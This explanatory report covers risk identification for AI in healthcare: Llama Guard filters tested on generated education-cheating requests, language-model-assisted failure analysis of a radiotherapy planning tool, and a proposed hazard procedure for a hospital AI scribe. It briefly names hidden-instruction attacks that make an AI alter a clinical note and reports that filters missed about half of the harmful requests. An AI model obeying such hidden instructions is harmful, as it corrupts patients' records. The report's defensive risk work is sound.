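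The incidents were more useful as test material. Kong gave a small language model the descriptions of 13 incidents related to education and had it write five harmful requests for each, such as asking for the answers to a science test before an exam. Three versions of the Llama Guard filter each caught 48% to 51% of the 65 requests. More than half of the requests were about cheating, because most of the incidents were. Kong did not compare these requests with ones written from the guides alone, so the experiment shows a weakness in the filters but not what the incidents added. No teachers or other specialists took part directly, and Kong recommends involving them in future.

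### FMEA on AI systems in hospitals

Radiotherapy provides some of the best counts of how many risks a new source adds to a list. Hospitals already use AI to outline organs and plan treatment, and MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas developed a web-based tool that does both, the Radiation Planning Assistant. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) by experts found 68 possible failures in one type of plan, and a later one found 290 across the whole process. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) tried to find more using language models.

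Physicists, engineers and software developers who knew the tool well each questioned a language model of their choice. The models produced 190 suggestions. The team discarded 44 as vague, implausible or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 that were not in the earlier analyses.

Only three of the 79 failures had a risk priority number above 125, the threshold for high risk in an earlier study. All three were about responsibility: a user assumes that the software has done the quality checks, a user leaves a task to somebody else, or nobody is assigned to check the outlines. At Erlangen, four of the 16 failures from staff reports scored above 125. The hospitals scored failures differently, and Erlangen had already left out trivial ones. Still, the comparison suggests that staff reports add fewer failures than language models do, but that a larger share of them are important.

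The models did poorly at rating priority. They gave the 79 failures an average risk priority number of 110, compared with the experts' 36, mostly because the models scored the failures as more severe and harder to detect. This is another reason to be careful with the severity labels in La Malfa and colleagues' study.

The figure of 79 depends on what counts as new. An earlier FMEA had already listed a failure to carry out necessary physics checks. Nair and colleagues counted a bypassed quality check separately because its cause was confusion about roles rather than too much trust in automation, but another team could reasonably have merged the two. Nair and colleagues also didn't publish how many suggestions matched the experts' earlier lists, which a capture-recapture estimate would need. Experienced staff might have found some of the 79 just by looking again, but it is impossible to know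 how many without a new workshop that used no language models.

Nair and colleagues showed the ten highest-scoring failures to two groups of users in South Africa, who found several plausible but thought their own safeguards made most of them unlikely. *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* gives stronger support, describing two problems at another hospital that closely resemble failures in the top ten. Staff there once kept an AI tool's default name for a patient's lymph nodes instead of the hospital's standard name, which lowered the planned dose. They were also sometimes unsure whether anyone had checked the tool's outlines. A change in regulatory requirements later forced the hospital to switch products for a time, and the replacement's outlines needed more correction.

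A general-purpose FMEA for AI would need to cover this kind of problem. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes one that includes unclear escalation paths and weak control of changes, as well as faults in data, models and software tools. For each failure, it lists the signs that would reveal it and the controls that could limit it.

Hospitals can also learn from each other's lists. Sarchosoglou, Genitsarios and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy*, merged 728 entries from ten analyses into 419 distinct failures and put them online. Users then submitted 14 failures, several of them new. The team also built a chatbot to discuss the failures. Its advice on seven test questions was sensible, but every answer contained some invented detail, usually a reference to the wrong part of a guideline.

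### A procedure for a hospital with an AI note-taker

The following procedure combines these methods and draws on evidence of what each one misses. Nobody has tested it as a whole. The hospital and its figures are invented, but most of the hazards come from published accounts.

The hospital has bought an AI note-taker, or ambient scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Such tools can also write referral and discharge letters and fill in the patient's record, as *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* explains. Their mistakes can be dangerous. In a presentation published by the National Academies, Jinoos Yazdany, who leads AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, described a patient who was supposed to stop taking the drug tacrolimus because of serious side effects, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue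 tacrolimus."

The hospital walks through the task with doctors, nurses, a receptionist, a medical secretary, someone from IT and a family doctor who receives the hospital's letters. They follow a note from the patient's consent to the moment when another clinician relies on it. Each person writes down hazards privately before the group talks. Nobody sees a taxonomy yet, because people who see a ready-made list tend to overlook what it leaves out.

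At every step they ask what could go wrong and what ensures that the step happens at all. The second question matters because AI note-takers leave things out more often than they make things up. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites Asgari and colleagues' study of AI-written notes, which found omissions at a rate of 3.45% and invented content at 1.47%. A doctor reading a fluent draft may well notice a wrong drug but not a missing one.

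The walk-through corrects for researchers' distance from the work, but it still depends on what staff remember and will admit in front of colleagues.

Someone who was not at the walk-through checks the resulting risk list against the 24 MIT subdomains and a specialised taxonomy. For example, *Beyond human ears* groups the risks of AI scribes under clinical accuracy, privacy, legal liability, transparency and communication between professions. *For the record*, a review of these tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, adds attacks that use hidden instructions to manipulate an AI system.

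Staff are so used to their own routine that they are unlikely to think of an attack or a slow loss of skill, and this step helps correct for that. It also helps to follow Wisakanto and colleagues' advice to consider harm from success as well as from failure, since even an accurate note can hurt a patient by recording a remark that the patient didn't want on file.

*Incidents elsewhere.* A third person, without seeing the other two lists, searches the public databases, asks the supplier and other hospitals, and reads what clinicians write online. Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026), in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, analysed 2,267 passages from Reddit forums for clinicians. Posters described notes that confused male and female patients, app crashes that lost whole consultations, and a supplier's formatting change that made one product unusable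 for them. One said that a productivity-first pay model discouraged doctors from proofreading.

Nobody has verified these accounts, and they can't show how common the problems are. But they can correct a team's belief that something could never happen, and they include mundane failures that journalists ignore.

Two people separately compare each hazard with the MIT list and record whether a category fits well, is too broad to suggest a remedy, or no category fits. The table shows how they might code five hazards.

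| Hazard | Closest MIT subdomain | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| The note continues a drug that the doctor stopped | False or misleading information | Too broad |
| The app crashes and loses the recording | Lack of capability or robustness | Too broad |
| Productivity targets discourage doctors from checking notes | Overreliance and unsafe use | Too broad |
| Hidden instructions make the AI alter a note | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | Good |
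| A regulatory change takes the product out of use | None | No good fit |

Sorting this way helps prevent the hospital from treating a hazard as covered just because a label can be read broadly enough to include it. The hospital writes its own, more specific entry for every hazard that no label fits well. If the two people disagree about a match, they record both answers. If staff disagree about severity, the hospital keeps the lowest and highest estimates with the reasons for each, which preserves more information than an average or a maximum.

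*Count what each source adds.* The hospital merges duplicates and notes where each hazard came from. Suppose it ends up with 62.

| Source | Hazards found | Found by no other source | Added in this order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff walk-through | 40 | 28 | 40 |
| Taxonomies | 18 | 8 | 13 |
| Incidents elsewhere | 22 | 9 | 9 |

The last column depends on the order of the steps. If the hospital had counted the incidents before the taxonomies, the incidents would have added 14 hazards and the taxonomies eight. The middle column doesn't depend on the order, so it is the better guide to which source the hospital could do without. The hospital should repeat the count for hazards that could injure a patient, since a source that adds only two hazards might add the two worst. Counting also helps the hospital avoid assuming that a method was worthwhile because it took a lot of work.

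*Test the main safeguard.* Most of these hazards reach a patient only if the doctor signs a note without noticing the error. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, put deliberate errors into five of 20 automated radiotherapy plans and had five physicists review them. The hospital could do the same with notes for fictional patients. The result would give it a measured value for one part of a calculation that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend, which splits a scenario into steps:

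chance of harm = chance of a serious error × chance that the doctor misses it × chance that someone acts on it

If one draft in 200 had a serious error, doctors missed one in ten of these errors, and other clinicians acted on one in five of the missed errors, one note in 10,000 would lead to harm. A hospital that produced 50,000 notes a year would expect about five cases a year. The test offsets staff's confidence in their own checking, but doctors who know about it will probably read more carefully than usual.

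*The hospital revises the list when reports arrive.* It builds a form like Erlangen's, with a short set of buttons for each stage and one for a new issue. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* comes with a standard form for incidents and near misses that the hospital could adapt. Unlike Erlangen, the hospital keeps complaints about outages and time pressure on the same list. Its software also counts the recordings that never produced a note and the notes that doctors signed within seconds, because these figures don't depend on anyone's willingness to report. The team reviews the list every few months and after each update from the supplier. This step corrects for hindsight and poor memory, and can reveal hazards that didn't exist when the hospital bought the tool.

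### What every step can miss

Almost all of these steps depend on somebody noticing a problem. If a note leaves out a symptom and nobody spots the gap, the error will not appear in the hospital's reports, in another hospital's account or in the doctor's memory, and adding more steps of the same kind would not help to find it.

The hospital also controls all the steps, including who takes part and what counts as harm. Outsiders are the people most likely to be left out. An AI note-taker records relatives who are in the room, and patients talk about people who are not, such as a partner who drinks. If the AI wrongly notes that the patient drinks, the patient may eventually see the mistake and complain, but the partner may never find out about a false claim concerning them.

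Published guidance may not prompt a hospital to think about patients, relatives and interpreters. *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a checklist for AI in end-of-life care, notes that general AI guidelines encourage involving patients but don't require it. The checklist treats families as people who are affected by the AI and have a stake in the data. The hospital could follow its example by holding a separate walk-through with all three groups and letting them use the reporting form.

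That still leaves out people who don't know that a recording mentions them. To find errors about them, the hospital would have to compare a sample of recordings with the finished notes. *For the record* recommends deleting data automatically where appropriate to protect privacy, so the hospital would need to compare them before the recordings are deleted.
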